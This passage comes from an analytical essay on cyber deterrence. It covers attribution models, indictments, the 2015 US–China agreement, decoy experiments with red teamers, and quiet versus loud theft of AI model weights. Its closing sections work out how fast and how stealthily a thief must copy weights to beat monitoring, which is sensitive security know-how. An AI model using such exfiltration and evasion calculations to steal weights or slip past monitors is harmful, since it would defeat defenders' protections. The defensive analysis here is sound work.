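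Baliga and colleagues cite Russian operations as evidence of such hiding. According to US officials, Russia's GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. These cases show that attackers like to borrow the identity of somebody with a bad reputation, but they don't confirm the model's prediction that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea and Iran had been quieter.

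### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Some improvements in attribution always help the defender in this model. Reducing false alarms is one, because it makes each alarm stronger evidence of an attack. Detecting more attacks is another, as long as the defender can identify the newly detected attackers as well as it identifies the others.

A defender can even be better off missing an attack than noticing it and punishing nobody. If the US notices attacks by teenagers that look like attacks by Iraq, it will hesitate to punish Iraq when Iraq does attack, so it would deter Iraq better if it never noticed the teenagers.

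Detecting more attacks can backfire when it is hard to tell who carried out the newly detected ones. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third look Israeli and the remaining third look Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance of being Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

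Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. The probability that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi falls to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking whenever it can. Since some Saudi attacks look Israeli, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating for those too, and Israel also starts attacking whenever it can.

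Seeking certainty about the culprit can also lead to more attacks. In another example, the US sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after 75% of North Korean attacks, and 25% of the time when there was no attack. North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack, and the US retaliates for two thirds of the suspicious traffic. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they are certain of the culprit in the quarter of its attacks where they find it. But suspicious traffic without the code is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained the code. The US retaliates for only a third of the traffic without the code, and North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%.

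Both results assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, so improving that evidence in secret can't hurt the defender. The model also leaves out the main practical use of detection, which is removing intruders. That benefit may outweigh the lost deterrence.

### Promising to retaliate

A defender decides whether to retaliate after the attack has happened, so retaliating can't prevent it. The defender would do better to promise retaliation in advance if it could make itself keep the promise, for example through a military doctrine that penalises commanders for departing from it. Baliga and colleagues prove that the best such promise makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more.

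But under the best promise, the defender retaliates after only some signals. In one example, the attacker wants the prize badly half the time and only mildly the other half. Weak evidence turns up equally often whether or not there was an attack, while strong evidence turns up three times as often after an attack as without one. Without a promise, the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With the best promise, the defender retaliates 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The attacker then attacks only when it wants the prize badly.

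Retaliating on the weak evidence never deterred anybody, because an attacker was just as likely to be punished after holding back. Once attacks become rarer, a larger share of the weak evidence comes from false alarms, so retaliating on it would more often punish an innocent party.

Baliga and colleagues apply this to Clarke and Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence of who launched an attack, as the Abu Dhabi case shows. They also criticise the Pentagon's 2018 strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. A defender gains most by threatening the attackers who respond most to threats, who may not be the ones who attack most.

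### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, every attacker suffers the same loss from retaliation, and each attacker's gain is measured relative to that loss. An attacker whose gain exceeds the loss will attack no matter what the defender knows. North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves may be in this position. The model also treats each attacker as a single decision maker, but a threat against a government may never reach the unit that takes the risks.

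The model also assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew the culprit. In practice, the defender may have no suitable way to retaliate, or may fear escalation. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert quoted in OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024), thinks naming state hackers has no effect on them because "they know you're not going to do anything". If he is right, better attribution won't deter them.

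False flags are harder to deal with. In the basic model, attackers can't choose which signal they leave. Baliga and colleagues add a version in which one attacker can imitate the others, and find that it prefers to imitate those who are aggressive and easy to detect and identify. In the earlier example, once the US is known to treat the North Korean code as proof, another attacker has a strong reason to copy it.

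China's reputation can protect it in a similar way, because a country that is widely suspected can claim that someone is framing it. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a large espionage network, to China, but acknowledged that another state might have run it from there to mislead them.

### Whether to blame anyone

Even a government that is sure of the culprit may prefer to say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice. In the model, an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it, and the victim gains g. If the attacker is invulnerable, the victim loses C by blaming it, for example because the victim looks weak when nothing follows. A victim that stays silent loses n, mainly because its inaction angers the public.

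If v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, blame brings v × g − (1 − v) × C, and silence brings −n. Blame is therefore the better choice when

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

With g = 2, C = 3 and n = 1, the victim should blame the attacker if it is more than 40% sure that blame will hurt the attacker. If public anger raises n to 2, the threshold falls to 20%. If n is 3 or more, the victim should blame the attacker even when this is very unlikely to hurt them.

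A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable may therefore still blame it. Edwards and colleagues see this in the US decision to publicly blame Russia for stealing the Democratic Party's documents, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work on the Russian government. Iran, by contrast, did not immediately accuse anyone over Stuxnet, which makes sense if it thought it couldn't hurt those responsible. These examples fit the theory partly because Edwards and colleagues can decide, after seeing what each government did, what it stood to lose. But they are a useful warning that some accusations are meant mainly for voters, so they shouldn't all be judged by whether the attacks stopped.

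If the victim isn't confident enough to blame on suspicion alone, a vulnerable attacker should attack unless the chance that the victim really knows is greater than G/l, where G is the attacker's gain and l is its loss from blame. If the loss is four times the gain, any chance above 25% is enough to stop it. An invulnerable attacker always attacks.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from better attribution, but this conclusion depends on how they define vulnerability. They count an attacker as invulnerable if nobody can trace its attack or if nobody can hurt it. Better attribution can't help against an attacker that nobody can hurt, but it could make an untraceable attacker vulnerable.

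### What each penalty takes away

Governments can choose among several penalties, which fall on different people.

| Response | What the attacker can lose | Who loses it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Deniability, and tools if the accusation includes technical details | The sponsor and the hacking unit | Does little to a state that others have already named |
| Indictment | Anonymity, safe travel, and freedom if arrested | The people charged | Needs evidence that can stand up in court |
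| Sanctions | Foreign money and business | People, companies or a whole economy | Does little to a state already under heavy sanctions |
| Private diplomatic threat | Trade or good relations | Leaders who can order hackers to stop | Leaders have to believe it |
| Counter-operation | Servers, access and time | The hacking unit | The unit can rebuild |

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the defender a harsher weapon always improves deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure of the culprit may use the mild weapon when it would otherwise have used the harsh one. Public naming could weaken deterrence in this way if it gives governments an easy way to look as though they have responded.

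An indictment requires nearly as much certainty about the culprit as a harsh penalty does, but it usually does little to the sponsoring state. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, explain that US prosecutors must convince a grand jury or judge that there is probable cause, and must be ready to prove guilt in public beyond reasonable doubt. Much of what intelligence agencies know is inadmissible or too sensitive to reveal. Prosecutors also have to name individuals, which the FBI did not do when it blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014.

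Hinck and Maurer counted 24 US cases since 2014 in which prosecutors alleged, or there was other reason to suspect, that a foreign state was behind hacking or online influence operations. Prosecutors had charged 93 people, and police had arrested about six of them (6%). An officer who stays in their own country probably faces a much lower risk of arrest. Hinck and Maurer call the charges' effect on state behaviour unclear. They see more promise in using charges to disrupt hackers, because charges let police seize servers and web domains, and the published details help other victims recognise the same group.

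Some indictments also respond to domestic pressure. US banks wanted a public response to the DDoS attacks they suffered between 2011 and 2013, and Hinck and Maurer say the March 2016 charges against a group of Iranians were largely an answer to that demand. Charges that come years after an attack may send the attackers a weaker message. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* asks whether states act more aggressively when they know charges will take a year or more.

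*Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) makes the strongest case that indictments can deter hackers who will never stand trial. Nguyen argues that a public charge labels the hacker a criminal outcast and damages his country's standing, so indictments tend to deter attackers who seek prestige but not those who want money. In her case studies, charges deterred Chinese military hackers, while North Korea's thieves carried on.

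Nguyen acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proven that indictments reduce attacks. Her finding also depends on how she classifies motives. For example, she classifies the SamSam attackers, whose attacks stopped after the US charged two Iranians, as thrill-seekers. But SamSam was ransomware, so the obvious motive is money. If the attackers were after money, the case counts against her theory.

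Nguyen also argues that threatening sanctions deters attackers better than imposing them, because an attacker already under sanctions has less to fear. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a second exposure harmed a state less than the first.

Public accusations may also work too slowly for their effect to appear in counts of attacks. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), which examines the accusations that followed Iran's 2022 attack on Albania, argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish that states disapprove of a kind of attack. That may be true, but whether attacks fell the following year can't confirm or refute it. Egloff and his co-author Smeets also see long-term uses for public attribution, but they warn that more of it isn't always better and that governments often misunderstand the risks.

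### The agreement of 2015

The most promising example of successful deterrence is the agreement Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. Each promised that his country would not steal intellectual property by hacking or support others who did. China had long denied such theft. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

Chinese intrusions fell. FireEye tracked 72 groups that were based in China or seemed to serve its government. It counted 60 intrusions in February 2013 and only a handful by 2016, The Christian Science Monitor reported. But FireEye saw the decline begin in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

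| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report on the army group APT1 |
| May 2014 | The US indicts five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets |
| Mid-2014 | FireEye sees Chinese intrusions start to fall |
| Weeks before the September 2015 summit | The US hints at sanctions on China |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi make their agreement |
| November 2015 | Xi chairs a forum on sweeping military reforms |
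| 31 December 2015 | China puts its military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force |

The agreement can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The indictments fit the dates better. *DOJ indictment of Russian hackers shows attribution is possible*, an opinion article in The Hill, makes this argument and says that espionage spiked briefly after the charges and then fell. The decline could still have had another cause, even though it followed the charges by only weeks.

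The decline may have had several causes inside China. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* suggests that some army hackers were moonlighting for private profit, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign later targeted them. Jamestown Foundation's *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* notes that stealing trade secrets does little to prepare an army for war. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, some of the groups were also attacking Chinese companies, and Xi may have seen them as a threat to his control. The reforms of late 2015 came too late to start the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign had begun by 2014.

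American pressure may still have mattered even if these explanations are right. The Strategist adds that China's leaders may not have known how much their hackers were stealing or how likely the hackers were to be caught. If so, Xi learned what his own officers were doing from Mandiant's report and the indictments. Public attribution would then have worked by alerting China's leaders, who faced the diplomatic consequences, to the risk their hackers were taking.

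Intrusions may also have become harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* reports unnamed officials' view that the indictments shifted much of the hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security. It also reports new attacks on pharmaceutical companies three weeks after the agreement. The second part of The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found few blatant breaches of the agreement, but says its ambiguous terms make a breach hard to prove, and predicts that more capable hackers will keep attacking China's priority targets. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a shift to stealthier hackers would lower its count even if the thefts continued.

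The US probably influenced China's behaviour, but how much is unknown. The conditions for success were also unusually good. China had valuable trade with the US to lose, the sanctions were still only a threat, and Xi had to give up only one kind of espionage. Even so, the deal lasted only about three years. Hinck and Maurer date its breakdown to late 2018, when the US unsealed further charges of Chinese economic espionage.

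### Deterrence or continuous disruption

Many defence experts have concluded from such cases that governments should stop relying on threats. They prefer persistent engagement, which means continuously watching adversaries' networks, gathering intelligence and disrupting their operations. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of its advocates, think that states have in effect agreed to compete in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict.

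Disruption doesn't depend on what the attacker fears. It can work on a gang in a safe haven or a state that ignores accusations, because losing a server delays them. It also needs less attribution, since a defender can disable a machine without knowing who controls it. But the machine may belong to an innocent person whom the attacker has hacked. The disruption also has to continue, as police learned when booters recovered within weeks of the seizures.

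Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the US think tank the Stimson Center, that governments have given up on deterrence too early. They want states to declare which attacks they will punish, agree on standards of evidence, and respond with sanctions, indictments and other lawful countermeasures, preferably with allies. They still want better defences, but doubt that these discourage attackers as much as policymakers assume. Microsoft funded the project, whose recommendations include closer cooperation between governments and security companies.

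They also object that the tools for disrupting an adversary's operations are often indistinguishable from the tools for attacking it. A state that finds American software in its networks can't tell whether the US is watching for attacks or preparing one. It may respond by putting its own software in American networks.

Supporters of persistent engagement say that constant low-level intrusions show deterrence doesn't work in cyberspace. Siebens and Pytlak reply that governments have never applied deterrence consistently. The evidence fits both readings, because no government has reliably punished these intrusions for long enough to show whether punishment deters them. Siebens and Pytlak explain that this is unlikely to change for espionage, because states spy on each other and don't want to face harsh penalties for their own spying.

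Baliga and colleagues' results support the call for declared consequences, but only where the evidence will be strong. They also suggest that shared standards of evidence can be dangerous, because if allies agree to act only on near-certain proof, attackers who leave weaker evidence will know they are safe. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes a middle position. It treats deterrence as a continuum of prevention and response whose effects build up over time, which leaves room for both disruption and punishment.

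The United States has prepared to retaliate against cyberattackers while also prosecuting them. In 2018 it let the head of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, make many decisions about retaliation with little consultation. In October 2025 the draft annual defence bill for 2026 included a requirement for the Secretary of Defense to develop a credible strategy for deterring cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure that the military depends on. Prosecutions, including that of Xu Zewei, continued into 2026. A company can't indict anyone or threaten a foreign government, and it usually has to choose its defences before it knows which attackers its government can deter.

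## Defences that rely on fear of detection and defences that do not

A company rarely knows in advance who will attack it, so it needs some defences that work even against an attacker who doesn't mind being seen. Defences work in four main ways:

| Defence | How it works | Whom it affects most | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Make the attack harder, whether or not anyone is watching | Every attacker without the skill to get past them | The attacker finds a way around |
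| Monitoring | Lets defenders notice intruders and throw them out | Attackers who need more time than the defenders do | The attacker finishes first |
| Evidence | Helps investigators identify the attacker later | Attackers who would lose a lot if identified | The attacker is out of reach or already notorious |
| Decoys | Waste attackers' time and make them doubt what they find | Attackers who have to explore an unfamiliar network | The attacker recognises them or never enters the network |

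Barriers include installing security patches promptly, requiring a second login step and limiting how much data can leave a network. AI developers can use such data limits to protect model weights. Barriers lower S, the attacker's chance of finishing uncaught, and they work even on an attacker who doesn't know about them. A help desk that refuses to reset passwords over the phone blocks Scattered Spider's usual trick, even if the caller has little fear of prison.

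Evidence includes forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a stolen copy of model weights, and logs that an intruder can't delete. It raises L, the attacker's loss if caught, but it deters only attackers who suspect it exists and who would suffer if identified, so it might worry a teenager in London but would do little to stop North Korea's thieves. Evidence can still help after an attack it failed to deter. In the invented case of the drug company, longer logs might have revealed the flaw that let the intruders in.

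### Slow answers to alarms

Suppose an extortionist needs six hours to get from the first login to encrypting a company's files. The monitoring software raises an alarm after one hour, but the staff take another eight hours to act, so they are three hours too late. Software that raised the alarm after one minute would still leave them about two hours too late. If the staff acted within an hour of the alarm, they would save the files even with the slower software.

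A spy who wants to stay in the network for three months loses almost all of that time if a defender acts after nine hours. Even an alarm that nobody answers may make the spy leave, if he realises that he has set it off. An unanswered alarm does not harm the extortionist, because he is going to announce the attack in a ransom note anyway.

Two tests by CISA's red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to find weaknesses, show the difference that responding to alerts makes. *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (eWeek, 2026) reports that one organisation's security team stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while the other's received alerts but largely let the attack continue. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one organisation didn't know about the breach until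 CISA told it. Its monitoring had apparently produced alerts that nobody recognised as signs of an intrusion.

CISA eventually took full control of both networks, but the quick response would have forced a real intruder to find another way in. The trade publication GRC Report explains that when the quicker team cut off CISA's first way in, CISA switched to an "assumed breach" test, in which the testers start from inside the network.

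Fear of detection can also keep attackers away from a network whose defenders would not have noticed them. In 2023 CISA imitated a patient state-backed intruder at a US federal agency without warning the agency's defenders. Nobody noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

### Professional hackers and decoys

The Tularosa Study tested how 139 professional red teamers, who break into networks for a living, react to decoys and to being told that decoys may be present. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results. Each participant spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys responded to scans almost exactly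 as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed.

The researchers also told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it had decoys. They assigned testers at random to the four resulting groups. The instructions asked everyone to act as an advanced persistent threat group and gather information without endangering later operations, which implied stealth but didn't require it. After exclusions, mostly because of technical problems and a late start, 123 testers remained.

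| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each tester reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known exploit, on real machines (average) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Decoys clearly hindered the testers. The paper's combined average of 1.4 reported exploits for the two decoy groups doesn't match its separate figures, but either way these groups reported far fewer successes. Thirteen testers without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055, when researchers usually want less than 0.05).

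The study had no human defenders, so these results didn't depend on anyone throwing the testers out. The decoys worked by wasting effort and causing confusion, so they should also slow an attacker who doesn't mind being seen. In the decoy groups, 35% of the data packets that testers sent went to decoys. Defenders who had been watching would have gained even more, because every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

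The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although the first two columns of the table suggest it might have had some. A few warned testers blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist. A company therefore can't rely on a bluff, at least on a tidy simulated network. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think a bluff might work better on a real network, where odd faults and mistakes could pass for traps.

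When decoys were present, the warning made testers less cautious at first. Warned testers touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, apparently because they went looking for the deception. In an earlier pilot study, testers told specifically to expect decoys slowed down, so the wording of a warning may matter.

Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning slowed testers down. The EternalBlue figures suggest that warned testers also attacked fewer real machines, whereas they should have attacked more if they had simply become better at avoiding decoys. The one tester who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes.

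Some of the published differences between the groups may be due to chance, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the comparisons that weren't significant. But another controlled experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), supports the main finding about decoys. In that experiment, false responses from a computer stopped participants from completing a data theft.

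### Reading caution from hackers' notes

The Tularosa study measured what testers did but not how much they minded losses. Researchers in ReSCIND, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, are trying to measure this aversion to loss as well, so that defenders can exploit it.

*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The data came from Operation 418, in which professional penetration testers spent two days attacking a simulated company and kept timestamped notes. The researchers assumed that a loss-averse hacker would work harder to keep existing access, for example by creating extra accounts or installing backdoors.

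The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to divide each hacker's notes into actions and label the ones that served to keep access, using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The model labelled about 14 such actions per hacker, with a range from 6 to 27. The researchers then compared these counts with the hackers' answers to a questionnaire about risk, which included statements such as "Taking risks makes life more fun".

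Hackers who described themselves as less fond of risk tended to have more of these actions in their notes, but the correlation was not significant (p = 0.065). It became significant (p = 0.045) when the researchers controlled for two other test scores and for whether the hacker was in the expert or the open division. However, the model as a whole was not significant (p = 0.133), and with four factors in a model, the chance that at least one will look significant when none of them matters is up to about 19%. Hans and colleagues report 17 participants, but their regression figures imply 19, and in such a small sample two people could easily change whether the result is significant.

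It's also unclear how accurate the labels are. GPT-4o had to give its reasons before each label, so researchers could check them, but Hans and colleagues don't report how often human experts agreed with the labels. Recognising a backdoor in a hacker's terse notes takes different knowledge from labelling things like political stance, which language models did as well as people in studies they cite. One of the three most common labels was "Valid Accounts", which means using a real user's login, and a hacker may do that simply to get in.

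Random labelling errors would tend to hide a link between caution and keeping access, but errors that depend on how people write could create a false one. A careful person may write fuller notes, which give GPT-4o more actions to count. To test for this, two experts could label a sample of the notes without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Until someone does that, the labels are a poor measure of a hacker's caution, though they may help researchers find interesting passages.

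### Unknown odds and conflicting definitions

Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, examined another kind of caution, ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Most people, for example, would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. An attacker may likewise prefer a familiar Windows server to an unfamiliar custom program. Ambiguity aversion matters for decoys because an attacker finds it harder to estimate S in a network that may contain them.

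Their data came from GAMBiT, a set of three experiments described in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025). Operation 418 was probably part of it, since the two projects had the same contract number, two-day format and two divisions. Each experiment had 19 or 20 skilled attackers. The first and third contained planted "triggers", such as a file of passwords that offered faster access but a higher risk of detection, and the second had none. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* gives only one result for the first experiment, that attackers with more skill made more progress, and doesn't report whether the triggers worked.

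Carney and colleagues used a language model to turn notes and network records into sequences of actions. A second program then estimated the probability that the attacker was avoiding the unknown, based on how new and complex an action was and how much its success had varied. Across 1,583 observations from 29 people, this estimate averaged 0.21, while an existing program's estimate for loss aversion averaged 0.44. The two averages aren't comparable, because nobody had calibrated either program on people whose biases were known, so they don't support Carney and colleagues' conclusion that loss aversion explains more of the hackers' behaviour.

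Researchers disagree on what loss aversion looks like. Beltz and colleagues count a hacker as loss-averse if he sticks with a risky shortcut, such as a planted password, because he doesn't want to give up what he has found. *PsybORG+* (Huang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) treats loss aversion as a preference for stealth. The same hacker could therefore count as loss-averse in one paper and not in the other.

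Huang and colleagues simulated attackers who choose between a quick, noticeable scan and a slow, stealthy one. If the quick scan has an expected loss of 1 and the slow one an expected result of 0, a simulated attacker with the average setting for low loss aversion (0.5) chooses the quick scan 38% of the time. With the average setting for high loss aversion (1.51), that falls to 18%. Their program identified the simulated attackers' biases with at least 83% accuracy, but it only had to recover settings that the researchers had chosen.

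### What volunteers don't risk

These experiments can't show how many real attackers are deterred by fear of detection, because the participants had almost nothing to lose. None of them faced arrest, a ruined mission or a diplomatic crisis. In Tularosa, employers didn't see how their staff had performed. If L is zero, the threshold is zero too, so even a tiny chance of success is reason enough to try. Carney and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no penalty equivalent to "getting caught".

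Experiments with professional testers can show which defences work without fear of detection. The decoys in the Tularosa study obstructed testers who had no reason to fear being caught. The researchers assigned testers to groups at random, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. Real attackers might become more cautious once they suspected a trap, which would make decoys more effective. But they also have more time to recognise decoys. More than half of the Tularosa testers said that their usual jobs lasted a week or more, while the study gave them only a day.

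Carney and colleagues propose an experiment in which an attacker who fails against an unfamiliar machine is likely to lose access to the network. Researchers could also cut the pay of anyone they catch. Either approach would show whether people become more careful when they have something to lose, although losing pay is much less serious than going to prison.

### One planted password and three attackers

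A company can plant a fake username and password in a file on its server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any attempt to log in with them raises an alarm. *Deception Techniques In Computer Security*, a survey of research on decoys, calls such planted items honeytokens and traces the idea to 2003.

A patient spy finds the password in his third week inside the network. If an alarm would hurt him nine times as much as the password could help him, then by the earlier threshold he should use it only if he is more than 90% sure that it's real. If he thinks that one password in five is fake, he should use none of them. The decoy then slows him down, but it raises no alarm, so the company still doesn't know that he is there.

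An extortionist four hours from encrypting the files finds the same password and hopes that it opens the backups. If he would lose only a tenth as much from an alarm as he would gain from a real password, he should try it unless he is more than about 91% sure that it's fake. So the decoy won't deter him, but he is much more likely than the spy to set off the alarm. The company may save most of its files if the alarm wakes somebody who can disconnect the affected machines within 20 minutes, but it won't save any if the alarm is an email that nobody reads until the next morning.

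An activist who wants to put a slogan on the company's website is happy to be noticed afterwards, but he needs access first, so a quick response can still stop him. If he realises that the password is fake, he may publish it as proof of a break-in, and the company would have to explain that it was a decoy. NoName057(16)'s volunteers would never find the password, because they flood websites with traffic from outside.

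### From quiet to loud

Better monitoring could have an unwelcome side effect, because an intruder who expects to be caught soon may see no reason to stay quiet. Suppose an intruder can copy files quietly for up to 30 days, grab ten days' worth at once and certainly be noticed, or leave. The table gives the average result of each choice, in days' worth of quiet copying, for one intruder who loses 1 if noticed and another who loses 12.

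| Chance of being noticed per day of quiet copying | Loss if noticed | Copy quietly | Grab at once | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 21.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 2% | 12 | 16.8 | −2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 7.7 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | 12 | −2.9 | −2 | 0 |

When the daily chance of detection is 2%, both intruders should copy quietly. If monitoring raises it to 10%, the one with more to lose should leave, and the one with less to lose should take what he can quickly, even though this makes more noise.

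The company may still be better off with a loud thief. He takes ten days' worth of files, but at a 2% daily chance of being noticed he would have quietly taken about 22 days' worth on average. The side effect is more serious if he also wipes the company's servers to cover his tracks. A barrier can reduce the temptation to be loud. If a limit on outgoing data cuts the grab to five days' worth, it brings him only 4, so he does better to keep copying quietly. With the better monitoring in place, he then takes less than nine days' worth on average.

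The evidence that real people behave like this is thin. In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues observed that deception made some testers slower and more careful but others less careful, perhaps out of frustration. The amount of data testers sent also varied most in the group that faced decoys without a warning, but decoys doubled the number of machines to scan, which would increase traffic anyway. The testers were asked to gather information, so the study can't show whether frightened intruders become destructive.

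APT1, APT12 and Careto didn't obviously become more destructive after their exposure either. But they were reacting to publicity, and an intruder who sees defenders closing in has much less time to decide what to do.

How a company should respond to an intruder depends partly on whether he is a spy or an extortionist. If he is a spy, it can make sense to watch him for a few days and find all his backdoors before closing them together, so that he can't get back in through one that is still open. If he is an extortionist, he may encrypt the company's files during those days. A company that can't tell which he is should probably cut him off immediately, because it can look for a spy's remaining backdoors later but may never recover encrypted files.

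## Quiet and loud theft of model weights

An extortionist can encrypt a company's files where they are, but someone who steals model weights has to copy them out of the victim's systems, which takes time for the largest models. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, base their estimates on a model similar to GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 3.6 terabytes. A thief who can send out 10 gigabits a second needs 48 minutes to copy them, while one limited to 10 megabits a second needs about 33 days. A smaller copy would take proportionally less time.

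A loud thief copies at full speed and accepts that the company will probably notice. He only has to finish before somebody cuts the connection. If the staff take eight hours to do that, he needs to copy at more than 1 gigabit a second. If they take an hour, he needs more than 8 gigabits a second, and if they take ten minutes, more than 48. A quiet thief copies slowly because he has to stay unnoticed until all the data is out.

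Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. A spy who steals half of a company's research files can still read them, but a thief who loses his connection after copying 70% of a model's weights may have nothing he can use.

But the attacker might get back in later and copy the rest. Brown and colleagues examined a defence in which the company keeps changing the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. They found a way around it for a single layer of a small model, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

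### A quiet thief's chances

In Brown and colleagues' model of a quiet theft, the thief has already broken into a server that holds the weights and needs T days to send them out. Each day the company has the same chance, p, of detecting him. If it detects him before he finishes, he fails. His chance of success is therefore

(1 − p)^T.

For a transfer of 33 days, this gives:

| Daily chance of detection | Chance of copying everything |
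|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 3% |

By the earlier threshold, L/(V + L), a thief whose loss if caught would be a tenth of the prize's value needs a 9% chance of success, and one whose loss would equal the prize's value needs 50%. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, only the first thief should try, and if it is 10%, neither should.

The same calculation can also be used to find the detection chance needed to deter a given thief. The company needs a daily chance of only about 0.3% to deter a thief who would lose nine times the value of the prize if caught, about 2% for one whose loss would equal the prize, and about 7% for one who would lose a tenth of it. Modest monitoring can therefore deter a very cautious state but have almost no effect on a gang with the same access.

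Nobody knows what p is at a real AI company. Brown and colleagues use 0.1% because they expect attackers to keep their activity low enough to stay hidden, but they call the figure highly situational. A company could estimate its own p by trying to steal its own weights, which RAND recommends in its 2024 study for companies that want protection from foreign intelligence services. But a few drills would give only a rough estimate. If the staff notice one of 20 one-day drills, the best estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. As p rises across that range, the thief goes from almost always succeeding to almost never succeeding.

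Using one average value of p can also make the company look safer than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitoring covers the server the thief is using, where it has a 10% chance of detecting him each day, and an even chance that it has a blind spot there and will never detect him. His chance of success is then 51%, because his risk doesn't build up over time if he is in the blind spot. If the company instead applied the first-day average of 5% to every day, it would put his chance at 18% and wrongly expect a thief who needs 50% to be deterred.

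Brown and colleagues' formula covers only the transfer, but a company may discover the theft after the thief has finished. If it does so with probability q, and he then suffers the same loss L while keeping the weights, the threshold becomes

L / (V + (1 − q) × L).

A thief who would lose as much if caught as he would gain from the theft needs a 50% chance of finishing to break even. An even chance of later discovery raises that to 67%, and if later discovery is certain, he can't expect to gain from the theft. For a thief who would lose only a tenth of what he would gain, the threshold rises from 9% to 10%, so he hardly has to change his plans.

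### When copying slowly helps

If the daily chance of detection is the same however fast a thief copies the weights, he should always copy as fast as he can, because finishing sooner leaves fewer days on which he could be caught. Real thieves would expect sending out a lot of data quickly to attract attention. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for this.

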